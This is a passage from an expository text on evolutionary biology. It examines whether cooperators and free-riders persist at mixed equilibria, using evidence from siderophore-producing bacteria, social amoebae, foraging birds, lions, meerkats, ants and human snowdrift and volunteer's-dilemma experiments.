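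Non-producers were associated with larger particles in the water. A cell drifting alone loses most of its siderophores to the surrounding sea, so if these losses determined where production was worthwhile, the drifting cells should have stopped producing instead. On a particle, cells live close together, so a non-producer is more likely to have a producer nearby. The pattern also agrees with the models in which the share of producers falls as more cells share the good. However, particles may differ from open water in other ways, including how much iron they hold.

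A retained uptake gene suggests that a strain uses other strains' siderophores, but it does not show that the strain increases relative to the producers. In *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017) tested directly whether such strains do. They collected 315 *Pseudomonas* strains from eight soil and eight pond communities on a university campus in Zurich. About 9 percent made little or no pyoverdine (less than 5 percent of the amount made by laboratory reference strains), compared with about 60 percent of the marine bacteria. Production in the Zurich strains varied continuously from none to very high, whereas the marine strains were either full producers or non-producers.

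Butaitė and colleagues then paired eight non-producers with producers from their own communities. Each non-producer competed against one producer whose pyoverdine it could use and one whose pyoverdine it could not:

| Competition in iron-poor medium | Non-producer won | Non-producer did not win |
|---|---|---|
| Usable pyoverdine | 4 | 4 |
| Unusable pyoverdine | 0 | 8 |

All eight non-producers grew worse than the producers when each strain grew alone, so the four wins by non-producers are good evidence that some wild non-producers can exploit their neighbours. Non-producers lost heavily in eight tests because pyoverdine that a cell cannot take up still binds the iron around it, leaving the cell with even less. The 16 producers in these tests made 11 different kinds of pyoverdine, so a non-producer's success depends heavily on which producers are nearby.

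The earlier calculation showed that mutation alone is unlikely to maintain so many non-producers. But the wins do not establish a mixed equilibrium, because the winning strains might keep winning once they were common.

The diversity of pyoverdines suggests another way for producers and non-producers to persist together. Butaitė and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which non-producers displaced producers whose pyoverdine they could use, but lost to producers whose pyoverdine they could not. The three types displaced one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and none won overall. Two of the types might not coexist without the third. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* strains with different pyoverdines failed to coexist in well-mixed cultures, according to *Forging the iron‐net*, a 2025 review. In a snowdrift game, by contrast, one producer and one non-producer can coexist without a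 third type. Biologists could tell the two cases apart by growing wild strains first in pairs and then in threes.

### Siderophore loss in infected lungs

*P. aeruginosa* can infect the lungs for many years in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that prevents the lungs from clearing themselves. Doctors collect samples repeatedly, so researchers can follow an infection over time. In *Study of pyoverdine type and production by Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, De Vos, De Chial and Cochez found that non-producers seemed to become more common the longer the bacteria had been in the lungs, and that these non-producers could still take up pyoverdine. The loss extends beyond siderophores. *Loss of Social Behaviours in Populations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports measurements of three secreted products that help cells obtain nutrients, all of which declined with the length of infection.

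Non-producers might spread in the lungs because they exploit producers, or because siderophores stop being useful there. The receptor for the siderophore pyoverdine helps to distinguish these explanations. Non-producers that exploit producers should keep the receptor for as long as producers remain, whereas cells that no longer benefit from siderophores should lose it whether or not producers are nearby. In *Long-term social dynamics drive loss of function in pathogenic bacteria* (2015), Andersen and colleagues found that the receptor disappeared only when producers had disappeared from the population, as expected if non-producers were exploiting them.

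*Microbial Primer*, a 2024 review, explains that after the bacteria lose siderophore production, they increase their use of another system, *phu*, which takes iron directly from haem, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin. This system seems to be less efficient than siderophores, but other cells cannot exploit it. According to the review, this shift rules out the idea that the lung makes iron scavenging unnecessary. Andersen, Ghoul and colleagues also report, in *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation*, that some lineages began to make unusually large amounts of pyoverdine. Non-producers were more common where these "super-cooperators" were present, as expected if they were living off the surplus.

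The evidence is strong but not conclusive. *Building the microbiome in health and disease* suggests that secreted products may help bacteria remodel the lung early in an infection and bring less benefit later. Haem could also become easier to obtain as the lung deteriorates, which would make siderophores less useful even though cells still needed iron. Infections that have lost their last producer are also usually older, so their bacteria have had more time to lose the receptor for any reason. The most convincing comparison is therefore between infections of the same age with and without producers.

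Experiments that imitate infected lungs and wounds also give mixed results. A mutant that lacks only the siderophore genes can exploit producers in some of these conditions, but in others it grows worse than they do or equally well. Exploitation is therefore possible in some parts of an infection but not all.

Even if exploitation is the cause, non-producers in the lung usually replace producers, and the receptor is then lost too. This resembles the shaken siderophore cultures, where non-producers gained whether they were rare or common. Some infections, however, keep both types. *High virulence sub-populations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa long-term cystic fibrosis airway infections* describes 118 strains from three patients. Two of the patients carried both strains that secreted very little and strains that secreted as much as an early reference strain or several times more. The two types may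 have been at a mixed equilibrium, but they may also have occupied different parts of the lung, or one may have been replacing the other.

### How selection changes DNA

A gene's sequence can hold traces of its past that a count of producers would miss. Balancing selection keeps two versions of a gene in a population, and differences between them build up slowly. If one DNA base in a billion mutates per generation, two versions that separated 10 million generations ago will differ at about 2 percent of their bases. After only 10,000 generations, a stretch of 10,000 bases would probably contain no difference except the one that selection acts on. Comparing sequences can therefore detect old mixtures but not young ones.

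Other histories leave different combinations of variation within a species and divergence from related species:

| History | Variation within the species | Divergence from related species |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing selection | High, with a few old and very different versions | Not raised |
| Arms race, in which new versions keep replacing old ones | Low | High |
| Relaxed selection, which removes fewer harmful mutations | High, with many slightly harmful changes | High |
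| Recurrent gene loss | Many separate, recent losses | Working copies look normal |

The results of the siderophore surveys look most like recurrent loss. Among the Zurich soil strains, close relatives were no more alike in pyoverdine production than distant ones, so non-producers must have arisen many times. Four of the eight sequenced non-producers had lost large parts of the gene cluster, while the other four had a complete cluster that was almost inactive. This rules out a single ancient pair of gene versions but not a mixed equilibrium, because new non-producers could keep replacing older ones while their total share stayed the same. The last test in the earlier table, for old alternative alleles, can therefore miss a mixed equilibrium when the gene is easy to lose. It would also miss a mixed strategy, which keeps behaviour variable without two versions of any gene.

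### Cheating and kin selection in social amoebae

The best evidence of balancing selection on social genes comes from *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba. When food runs out, up to hundreds of thousands of cells gather into a slug, which then becomes a fruiting body. Some of the cells die to form a stalk, which lifts the others so they can disperse as spores. Several strains may join the same fruiting body, and a strain that contributes fewer cells to the stalk can leave more spores. Biologists call such strains cheaters and readily find them in nature.

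In *Genomic Signatures of Cooperation and Conflict in the Social Amoeba*, Ostrowski, Shen and colleagues (2015) examined how cheating had affected the evolution of the genes that influence it. They compared more than 150 genes that an earlier screen had found to affect cheating with the rest of the genome, in 20 wild strains, mostly from Texas and Virginia, and in a sister species.

The genes varied more within the species than randomly chosen parts of the genome, which counts against an arms race. But they had fewer protein-changing differences from the sister species than other genes did, which counts against both an arms race and relaxed selection. The Texas and Virginia populations were also more alike at these genes than elsewhere in the genome, as expected if selection were keeping the same versions in both places. Neighbouring variants tended to occur together in a small number of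 combinations, which is another sign that the versions are old. Ostrowski and colleagues concluded that cheating had led to a stalemate in which selection favours cheaters only when they are rare.

One result did not fit balancing selection, which normally keeps variants at intermediate frequencies. The cheating genes had fewer variants at these frequencies than other genes did, and an excess of new variants that had already become common. Ostrowski and colleagues took this to mean that some variants had spread quickly. A possible explanation is that versions of these genes rise and fall in turn without any of them taking over. Such cycling preserves variation, but the population would not be at a mixed equilibrium. Two of the genes also showed the rapid divergence typical of an arms race.

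A larger problem is that the genomes do not show how the natural versions of these genes affect behaviour. The genes are on the list because mutations in them change how well a strain cheats in the laboratory. Their natural versions might differ in something else, such as growth or resistance to disease, and selection might be preserving them for that reason. Ostrowski and colleagues left the effect of the natural versions on cheating for later work. Until somebody measures it, the genomes show that selection has maintained variation in genes connected with cheating, but not that it has maintained cooperators and cheaters.

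In 2018, Noh and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion in *Genetic signatures of microbial altruism and cheating*, reporting signs of rapid adaptive evolution consistent with social conflict in the wild. This looks more like an arms race than a stalemate, but both findings can be right, since different social genes may have different histories. In *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum*, the amoebae's social abilities declined when they no longer had a social stage, so selection had presumably been maintaining those abilities in nature. The paper infers past conflict from this decline. The result supports competition within fruiting bodies, but either a lasting arms race or a stable mixture would produce the same decline.

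Noh and colleagues also found evidence that the stalk evolves through kin selection. A stalk cell leaves no offspring, so selection can act on a gene used only in stalk cells through the spores they help. If a harmful mutation in that gene reduces the spores' fitness by s, and relatedness within the fruiting body is r, selection against the mutation has a strength of only about rs. With a mutation rate of u, its expected frequency is

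q = u/(rs).

Harmful mutations are therefore twice as common at a relatedness of one half as in an equally important gene that affects only the cell carrying it, but only 11 percent more common at a relatedness of 0.9. This excess comes from relaxed selection, so it should appear both within and between species.

Belcher and colleagues applied this reasoning to *P. aeruginosa* in 2022 and to the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* in 2023. In both species, genes for apparently cooperative traits, such as secreted molecules, varied more and had diverged more than genes for private traits. The combination fits kin selection better than balancing selection, which would not raise divergence. However, these results are averages over many genes, so a few genes with stable alternative versions could go undetected. Kin selection can also act on a gene at a mixed equilibrium if the benefits of cooperation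 are nonlinear.

High variation in a social gene is therefore weak evidence of a mixture if biologists have not also checked divergence. Variation was high in both the amoeba's cheating genes and the two bacteria, but divergence was low in the amoeba's genes and high in the bacteria. What maintains cooperation may differ between species.

### Reading stability from one sample

A survey taken at one time shows the share of non-producers but not whether that share is changing. The 9 percent in Zurich could be an equilibrium, or non-producers could be taking over or dying out. DNA helps only a little, because versions of a gene that selection kept in balance remain in a population for some time after that selection stops.

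Similar shares of non-producers in separate places are slightly more informative. Butaitė and colleagues found non-producers in 14 of 16 communities, sampling about 20 strains from each. If non-producers made up 9 percent of every community, chance alone would leave two or three of the 16 samples without any. The communities could therefore all have had the same share, as they would if each had settled at the same equilibrium. But they were all on one campus, and bacteria moving between them could have evened out the shares.

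Surveying the same ponds again would be a better test. With 315 independent strains, the estimate that 9 percent are non-producers has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a second survey of the same size would detect a rise to about 13.5 percent. Non-producers with an advantage of 1 percent per generation would reach that share in roughly 45 generations, or about half a year if the bacteria divide every few days. If the share had not changed after several years, a takeover would be unlikely. To confirm an equilibrium, researchers would still have to raise the share in some samples of pond water, lower it in others and see whether it returned to its original level.

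## Animal experiments and field studies

A flock of birds can reach a mixture of contributing and free-riding within days because each bird can switch between the two, whereas microbial strains reach one over generations, as one type outgrows the other. Researchers can therefore watch animals adjust to payoffs directly, although the resulting mixtures seldom consist of some animals that always contribute and others that always free-ride.

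### Finders and joiners

In many flocks, some birds search for food while others wait for a find and join in. Biologists call searching "producing" and joining "scrounging", and Barnard and Sibly described the choice between them as a game in 1981. In Vickery and colleagues' 1991 version, a bird cannot do both at once.

Suppose that a share q of a flock of G birds scrounges. Each producer finds one patch of F seeds per unit of time, eats a of them before anyone arrives, and splits the rest equally with all the scroungers. The intakes are then

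producer: a + (F − a)/(1 + qG),

scrounger: (1 − q)G(F − a)/(1 + qG).

More scroungers mean fewer finds and more birds at each one, so a scrounger's intake falls steeply as q rises. The two intakes are equal at

q* = 1 − a/F − 1/G.

The fraction a/F is the finder's share, which corresponds to the private share of a public good. With 10 seeds in a patch, 2 of them for the finder, and five birds in the flock, q* is 60 percent, or three scroungers:

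| Scroungers in the flock | Intake of each producer | Intake of each scrounger | Average intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2 |

In a flock this small, a bird can gain by switching roles even when producers and scroungers eat equally. If one of the three scroungers starts to search, only two are left to share its finds, and its intake rises from 4 to 4.7. With two scroungers, no bird gains by switching, yet scroungers eat nearly twice as much as producers. If every bird independently scrounges with the same probability, the stable probability is 48 percent, not 60. The gap closes as flocks get larger.

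An experimenter should expect birds that copy better-fed flockmates to end up with equal intakes. Birds that compare their own intake under each tactic would stop switching to scrounging sooner, so there would be fewer scroungers.

Mottley and Giraldeau (2000), in *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria*, used equal intake as their criterion for equilibrium. They kept three captive flocks of spice finches in an apparatus where each bird was clearly either producing or scrounging at any moment. As the share of scroungers rose, the scroungers' feeding rate fell linearly, while the producers' rate fell slightly or not at all. When the birds could alternate between tactics, they changed how often they used each one, and the flocks converged on the predicted mixture after five to eight days.

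The finch experiment is a stricter test than most of the microbial ones because its prediction came from measured feeding rates. But the payoffs were seeds per second, not offspring, so the experiment shows that birds can reach an equilibrium in food intake but leaves open whether natural selection has brought a population to one.

Other experiments on captive birds changed the payoffs. *Wild Carib grackles play a producer–scrounger game* (Morand-Ferron, Giraldeau and Lefebvre, 2007) describes one in which Giraldeau's group weighted the covers over the food. Producing then took more effort, and the birds did less of it. In others, the birds scrounged more when the seeds were spread so that finders kept a smaller share, as the formula predicts.

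### Thieves at a puddle

Morand-Ferron and colleagues studied the game in wild Carib grackles in Barbados. These birds sometimes dip dry food in water, which makes it quicker to eat, and other grackles steal the softened pieces. The experimenters put about 200 pellets of dog food beside a puddle and filmed the birds for an hour at a time, in 85 trials. They counted dunking a pellet as producing and stealing one as scrounging.

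The researchers changed the difficulty of each tactic separately. They made stealing harder by replacing a round puddle with a long, narrow one of the same area, so that birds could stand farther apart. The success rate of attempted thefts fell from 48 to 37 percent. They made dunking harder by closing a gap in a fence between the food and the water, which lengthened the average trip from 2.4 to 6.6 seconds.

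The share of scroungers shifted in the expected direction each time. It rose when dunking became harder and fell when the gap reopened. It also fell when stealing became harder, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It rose clearly when stealing became easy again. Scroungers also waited longer for a successful theft when they made up a larger share of the birds at the puddle.

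The last result is weaker than the finch experiment's because Morand-Ferron and colleagues used natural variation in the share of scroungers instead of setting it themselves. They also did not measure how dunkers' payoffs changed with that share, so the data do not show that scroungers do better than dunkers when rare and worse when common.

Overall, dunkers took an average of 104 seconds from landing to eating, and thieves took 130. The difference was not significant, and Morand-Ferron and colleagues concluded that the payoffs were equal. But the times varied so much that a sample of about 160 observations could easily have missed a real difference of 25%.

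Of 25 marked birds observed under both puddle shapes, 22 both dunked and stole, three only dunked and none only stole. When stealing became harder, 15 birds did less of it and seven did more. Such opposite responses are unsurprising in a game of this kind, since stealing becomes more rewarding for some birds once others have given it up. Birds that stole most at one puddle also tended to steal most at the other, with a correlation of 0.84. The flock was therefore neither a polymorphism of fixed types nor a set of identical birds following one mixed strategy.

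### Differences that last for years

De Groot, Wijnhorst and colleagues report lasting differences of the same kind among house sparrows in *Among-trait covariance and cross-year repeatability for direct and indirect individual effects* (2026). They caught 245 wild sparrows on Norwegian dairy farms over two winters and let them forage in trios on a board with 36 sand-filled wells, 14 of which hid millet. Each bird foraged with every possible pair of partners from its group of six. Electronic tags recorded which bird reached a well first and which joined it later.

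Birds that found more food joined others less. Differences between individuals accounted for 21 percent of the variation in finding and 15 percent of the variation in joining, and these differences largely persisted among birds tested in both winters. In *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017) linked such differences to how sociable a bird is and how fast it learns. Lasting differences could therefore come from ability or temperament as well as from two inherited foraging strategies.

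The sparrows also affected each other as negative frequency dependence predicts. A bird that found more food had partners that found less and joined more. The effect was small. The identity of both partners explained about 3 percent of the variation in finding and 6 percent in joining. Part of the effect may not reflect choice, because a bird that uncovers many wells leaves fewer for others to discover and more to join.

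These trials provide little evidence about equilibrium. In Vickery's model, a trio should contain no scroungers, because a lone scrounger gets half of what the two producers leave after taking their finder's share, which is always less than the full patch it could have found by searching. Yet joining made up about 29 percent of the visits that de Groot and colleagues counted. The model probably does not fit the set-up. The first bird at a well almost never emptied it, and a sparrow did not have to give up searching in order to join, since it could do both within the same 15 minutes.

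### Whether searching is cooperation

Motro's model, described earlier, treats birds that search for food as cooperators. The payoffs support this because a flock eats most when every bird searches, a lone scrounger does better than the searchers, and a lone searcher does better than the scroungers around it.

However, a producer searches in order to eat, and would search just as hard without a flock. The others benefit only because it cannot keep them away. Bozdag and Greig's comparison with squirrels, whose buried nuts other animals steal, fits the grackles especially well. A stolen pellet goes entirely to the thief, so dunking does not produce a public good.

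Finches search for food to feed themselves, but yeast cells also make invertase to feed themselves, so excluding the finches on that ground would mean excluding yeast too. The more useful distinction is how much the actor keeps. A finch that eats a fifth of its find before others arrive keeps a far larger share than a yeast cell that captures 1 percent of the sugar it releases. The bird experiments are good evidence that animals can settle at a mixture of tactics when each tactic does best while it is rare, but poor evidence about why animals make substantial sacrifices to help others.

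### Lions that lead and lions that lag

A lioness that helps defend her pride's territory against intruders risks injury, but the whole pride keeps the territory, including members that hang back. Heinsohn and Packer tested how evenly lionesses share this risk in *Complex cooperative strategies in group-territorial African lions* (1995). They played recorded roars of unfamiliar lions to resident females to simulate an intrusion without risking a fight, and watched which females approached and in what order.

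The same females consistently led the approach, while others lagged behind. Leaders recognised which companions lagged but did not punish them, which counts against reciprocity as an explanation. When Heinsohn and Packer varied the playback, some females that usually lagged joined in when they were most needed, and others fell even farther behind.

A pride may contain several kinds of female. Those that always lead and those that always lag look like the fixed types in a polymorphism. A female that steps forward only when her help matters follows a rule, like a responder in the snowdrift game. Lions also vary in how much they contribute to hunting. *Group hunting behaviour of lions* sorted individual behaviour in 64 communal hunts into refraining, conforming to what the others did, and actively pursuing. These classes do not establish that the lions are at an equilibrium, because a statistical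 method can sort behaviour this way whatever the payoffs are.

Nobody can say whether the lions' mixture is stable without knowing what leading and lagging do to survival and reproduction. The missing data include:

- how often leaders and laggards are injured or killed in real encounters,
- how many cubs each raises over a lifetime,
- whether laggards lose out in prides with few leaders, and
- whether daughters behave like their mothers.

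Laggards might also make up for their absence in other ways, such as hunting or nursing more. The playback project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan to estimate the consequences of cooperation from 22 years of records on births and deaths. Even records that long may be too short, because detecting a 20 percent difference in lifetime numbers of cubs would take about 400 lionesses of each type if those numbers vary as much as offspring did in the earlier example.

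Comparing leaders with laggards in the same pride would also be misleading, because free-riders can do better within every group even at a stable mixture. *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a 2022 essay on the website Prosocial World, presents the lions as an example of group selection in the wild, in which the advantage of better-defended prides offsets the losses of brave individuals. Testing this explanation would also require comparing prides, because low payoffs for leaders within their own pride would fit either group selection or a stable mixture.

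Kin selection is a serious alternative explanation for cooperation in lions. *A Molecular Genetic Analysis of Kinship and Cooperation in African Lions* (1991) used DNA fingerprinting to show that female companions are always closely related, so a lioness that leads is protecting her relatives' cubs as well as her own. Males are a better test because their companions may be close relatives or unrelated. In *Cooperation in male lions*, Grinnell, Packer and Pusey (1995) found that males' responses to recorded roars did not depend on kinship or on how their companions behaved. Groups of two or more resident males always approached the roars. Lone males that heard three intruders still approached in five of eight trials.

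Males can therefore defend a pride together without being related, but they did not show the lasting differences in contribution found among females. Evidence for a mixed equilibrium would need to include both such differences and cooperation that relatedness does not explain, in the same animals.

### Meerkats on guard

Biologists once explained guarding in meerkats mainly by kin selection or reciprocity. Later models suggested that guarding may simply be the best thing an animal can do for itself when its stomach is full and nobody else is on guard.

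Clutton-Brock, O'Riain and colleagues (1999), in *Selfish Sentinels in Cooperative Mammals*, found support for the selfish explanation of guarding. Meerkats guarded from safe places, and those living alone also spent time on guard, although they had no companions to warn. Group members seldom took two turns in a row, but they did not follow a regular rota, as they might if they were repaying each other. Animals given extra food guarded more and returned to guard duty sooner.

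The feeding result is what condition-dependent behaviour predicts, with the same animal guarding or foraging according to its hunger.

Yet the model's second condition, that no other animal is on guard, gives the payoffs the structure of a snowdrift game. Suppose that a lookout is worth 4 to each member of a pair, and that an animal that guards loses food worth 1 if it is well fed and 5 if it is hungry. The hungry animal never guards. The well-fed one guards only if its partner does not, and two well-fed animals would each prefer the other to do it. Hunger determines who guards, just as possession of a territory determines who defects under the Bourgeois rule.

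Feeding every member of a meerkat group would test whether guarding depends on hunger alone or also on whether another animal is already on guard. If only hunger matters, several meerkats should guard at once. If both matter, the group should have a lookout for more of the day, but still rarely more than one at a time.

*Meerkat helpers increase sentinel behaviour and bipedal vigilance* reports that helpers of both sexes were more likely to guard once dependent pups had joined the group on foraging trips. Pups do not make helpers any better fed, so the change suggests that helpers guard partly to protect the pups, not only out of self-interest. However, pups might also attract predators, which would make guarding more useful to the guard itself.

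### Ants that do not work

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* comes closer to the fixed types of the basic model. It has no separate queens and workers; ordinary females both lay eggs, without mating, and do the colony's work. Some colonies also contain larger females that lay more eggs and do little work. In *Cheater genotypes in the parthenogenetic ant Pristomyrmex punctatus* (2009), Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues showed that at least some of these "cheaters" belong to a genetically distinct lineage that arose within the species. Because offspring are copies of their mothers, workers and cheaters breed true.

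In *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies*, Dobata and Tsuji (2013) put workers and cheaters together in laboratory colonies. The cheaters survived and reproduced better than the workers, but groups of only cheaters produced no offspring.

Cheaters thus need workers, but the two types may not reach a stable mixture. In a snowdrift game, a few workers among many cheaters would do better than the cheaters, because their work would also secure their own reproduction. But Dobata and Tsuji's results suggest a prisoner's dilemma within the colony, in which cheaters increase until too few workers remain and the colony fails. Comparing colonies that start with 5, 50 and 95 percent workers would show whether workers ever have the advantage.

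Cheaters can still persist if they reach new colonies before their own collapse. Let p be the share of colonies that contain cheaters, β the rate at which each would infect others if all the rest were free of cheaters, and e the rate at which infected colonies die. If uninfected colonies replace the dead ones, then

dp/dt = βp(1 − p) − ep, so p* = 1 − e/β.

If an infected colony lasts four years on average and could infect another every two years, half of all colonies contain cheaters at equilibrium. If infected colonies die faster than they can infect others, the cheaters disappear. As in an epidemic, cheaters spread most easily when most colonies are uninfected, so the proportion of infected colonies is stable even though no single colony has a stable mixture of cheaters and cooperators.

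Findings on the ant fit this picture. Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*, describe a single cheater lineage that persists by spreading between colonies, which is evidence against repeated mutation as the source of cheaters. Colonies can also merge, according to *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus*, so cheaters may have more than one way to enter them. *Discrimination against non-nestmates functions to exclude socially parasitic conspecifics* (Nakamura and Dobata, 2025) presents evidence that the ants keep such parasites out by rejecting outsiders, which lowers β in the model.

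A field experimenter could test the role of movement by fencing off some colonies. If cheaters persist by infecting new colonies, they should die out behind the fences along with the colonies they exploit. If the mixture is stable within colonies, both types should persist in the fenced colonies.

### The spider studies

Social spiders once seemed to be another example of a natural polymorphism. Pruitt and Goodnight (2014) reported that colonies of *Anelosimus studiosus* contain docile and aggressive individuals, that the difference is inherited, and that the proportions vary from site to site. They argued that selection between groups had adapted each colony's mixture to its site.

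These results can't be used as evidence. Journals began retracting Pruitt's papers in 2020 because of problems with the data. Popular Science, which named Pruitt one of its "Brilliant 10" young scientists in 2015, has since added a note about Pruitt's forgeries and a university investigation to that profile. Much of the literature on mixed temperaments in this spider relies on Pruitt's data, so new data are needed to establish whether the mixtures are real.

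In the paper's own samples, the mixture at the same site also differed significantly between years, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed local optimum. Even if a mixture maximised a colony's success, it would not have to be a mixed equilibrium, as the snowdrift game illustrates.

### How the cases compare

The other cases pass different parts of the tests set out earlier:

| Animals | Advantage when rare | Equal payoffs | Response to changed costs or benefits | Fixed types |
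|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive finches | Yes, for scroungers | Yes, in feeding rate | Yes | No |
| Wild grackles | Scroungers' payoffs fall as they become common | No difference found in feeding time | Yes | No, but lasting differences |
| Wild-caught sparrows | Weak, indirect evidence | Not measured | Not tested | No, but lasting differences |
| Lionesses | Not tested | Not measured | Some respond to need | Possibly |
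| Meerkats | Not tested | Not measured | Yes, to food | No |
| *Pristomyrmex* ants | Cheaters gain within colonies; rare workers not tested | No, within colonies | Not tested | Yes |

The finches and grackles come closest to a mixed equilibrium, but they are feeding themselves. Lionesses more clearly take risks that benefit others, but data on their lifetime payoffs are missing. The ants are the only animals here known to have fixed types, and the mix of types probably depends on ants moving between colonies.

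Temporarily removing the main contributors would be more practical than measuring lifetime payoffs. If the lionesses that usually lead were absent, females following a flexible rule should take their place at the next playback. Fixed laggards would still hang back, so the share of leaders could recover only through births or the arrival of new females. The same experiment would work with grackles. If the birds that mostly dunk were removed, others should replace them within hours or days.

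## People in experiments and in everyday life

Like the finches and grackles, people can switch between contributing and free-riding within minutes. They also adopt customs from others and differ genetically. A stable mixture of cooperation and free-riding could therefore come from learning during an experiment, cultural change or natural selection.

Partial cooperation could result from people copying successful strategies or from differences in reproduction, and the mixture alone is not enough to tell which, because both processes change a population in the same direction. If students in a laboratory cooperate as often as expected in a snowdrift game, the game probably describes the payoffs they respond to. This does not show that human ancestors played snowdrift games, or that selection favoured genes for playing them, because a general ability to notice which choices bring higher payoffs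 would be enough. The payoffs also differ, since experimenters pay in money and selection depends on offspring.

*Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) compares six explanations for helping in anonymous, one-shot games. In five of them, helping in the laboratory does not benefit the helper and is a habit that developed elsewhere, for example among acquaintances who met repeatedly or in tasks with nonlinear benefits. The sixth is that groups with cooperative customs outlast others in competition between groups. Differences between societies seemed to support this explanation until Lamba and Mace found, as Raihani and Bshary report, that communities within one culture can differ about as much as whole cultures do.

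### Snowdrift games between students

*Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007) tested the basic two-player model on 96 students. Pairs played anonymously for 12 rounds, half of them in a snowdrift game and half in a prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game the benefit was 300 and the cost 200, so the formula for single random encounters predicts cooperation in 100/200, or 50 percent, of choices. The students cooperated 48 percent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the formula predicts no cooperation, students cooperated 29 percent of the time.

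The match in the snowdrift game is weaker evidence than it looks, because players who tossed a coin or took turns would also cooperate half the time. The students' earnings help to rule out turn-taking. A snowdrift pair earns nothing if both defect and a total of 400 otherwise, so partners who never defected together would average 2,400 each over 12 rounds. The students averaged about 1,740, which means both partners defected in about 27 percent of rounds. Two players who each cooperated at random 48 percent of the time would both defect about as often (0.52² is 0.27).

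It is harder to rule out that people chose at random. With the benefit still at 300, lowering the cost to 60 would raise the predicted rate of cooperation to 89 percent, and raising the cost to 270 would lower it to 18 percent. Random choice would give 50 percent in both games, so an experiment with these costs would be a much better test.

The students also reacted to their partners. Kümmerli and colleagues classified a third of them as repeating a choice that had just scored well and changing one that had not, and a fifth as playing a form of tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, men cooperated less with men than with women. Nobody knew their partner's sex, so the men were presumably responding to their partners' moves. Reciprocity could therefore explain some of the cooperation in both games. Only the four highest scorers in each game won real money, so the students' true incentives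 differed somewhat from the payoffs they saw. Giving players a new partner every round and paying them for every point would remove both problems.

### Volunteering in groups of different sizes

The volunteer's dilemma leads to the more specific prediction that, as groups grow, each person will volunteer less often and more groups will have no volunteer.

Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested students in groups of two and five, each of whom made a single choice. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, had 648 people make one choice each, nearly all of them in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. A volunteer gave up either 50 or 80 percent of the benefit. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share at the mixed equilibrium:

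| Group size | Experiment | Predicted, cost 50% | Observed, cost 50% | Predicted, cost 80% | Observed, cost 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Diekmann | 50% | 61% | – | – |
| 3 | Kopányi-Peuker | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | Diekmann | 16% | 28% | – | – |
| 15 | Kopányi-Peuker | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | Kopányi-Peuker | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | Kopányi-Peuker | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

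The prediction is roughly right for small groups but badly wrong for large ones, where the volunteering rate levelled off at about a fifth. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. At the predicted rates, about half of the groups of 15 would have had at least one when volunteering had the lower cost, and about a fifth when it had the higher cost. The extra volunteers raised their groups' earnings. In high-cost groups of 15, members earned about four and a half times what they would have earned on average at the mixed equilibrium.

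### Noisy choice

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found similarly mixed support for the predictions in groups of 2 to 12. People volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, although they were predicted to do so more often.

Goeree, Holt and Smith explain this by noisy choice. At an exact equilibrium, people detect even the smallest difference in expected payoff. With noisy choice, they usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one, and they do so less often when it would lose them more. If A is what a player expects to gain by volunteering, the probability of volunteering is

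1/(1 + e^(−λA)).

When λ is zero, players choose at random. When λ is very large, they always take the better option. In this experiment everyone received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. If each of the other N − 1 players volunteers with probability x, then

A = 0.8(1 − x)^(N−1) − 0.2.

Since x also has to be the probability that the first formula gives, the two equations together determine how often people volunteer. Economists call the solution a quantal response equilibrium. The reanalysis in *Application* fitted the model to the data and estimated λ at about 11, which gives these results:

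| Group size | Volunteers, exact equilibrium | Volunteers, noisy choice | Groups with no volunteer, exact equilibrium | Groups with no volunteer, noisy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Noise pulls every volunteering rate towards one half, so it lowers volunteering in pairs and raises it in large groups. In a group of six, a player expects to lose about 0.07 by volunteering, but the loss is small enough that 31 percent volunteer anyway. Even a player who was certain that somebody else would volunteer would volunteer about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, about ten people volunteer in a group of 100, far more than needed, so the chance that nobody volunteers is close to zero, compared with about 25 percent at the exact equilibrium.

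The model needs only one adjustable number to reverse the wrong prediction, which strongly supports it. But "noise" covers anything the experimenters did not measure, including generosity. If mistakes were the only cause, more expensive mistakes should be rarer. Kopányi-Peuker found no significant effect of cost in groups of 15 or more, but with only 39 to 103 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

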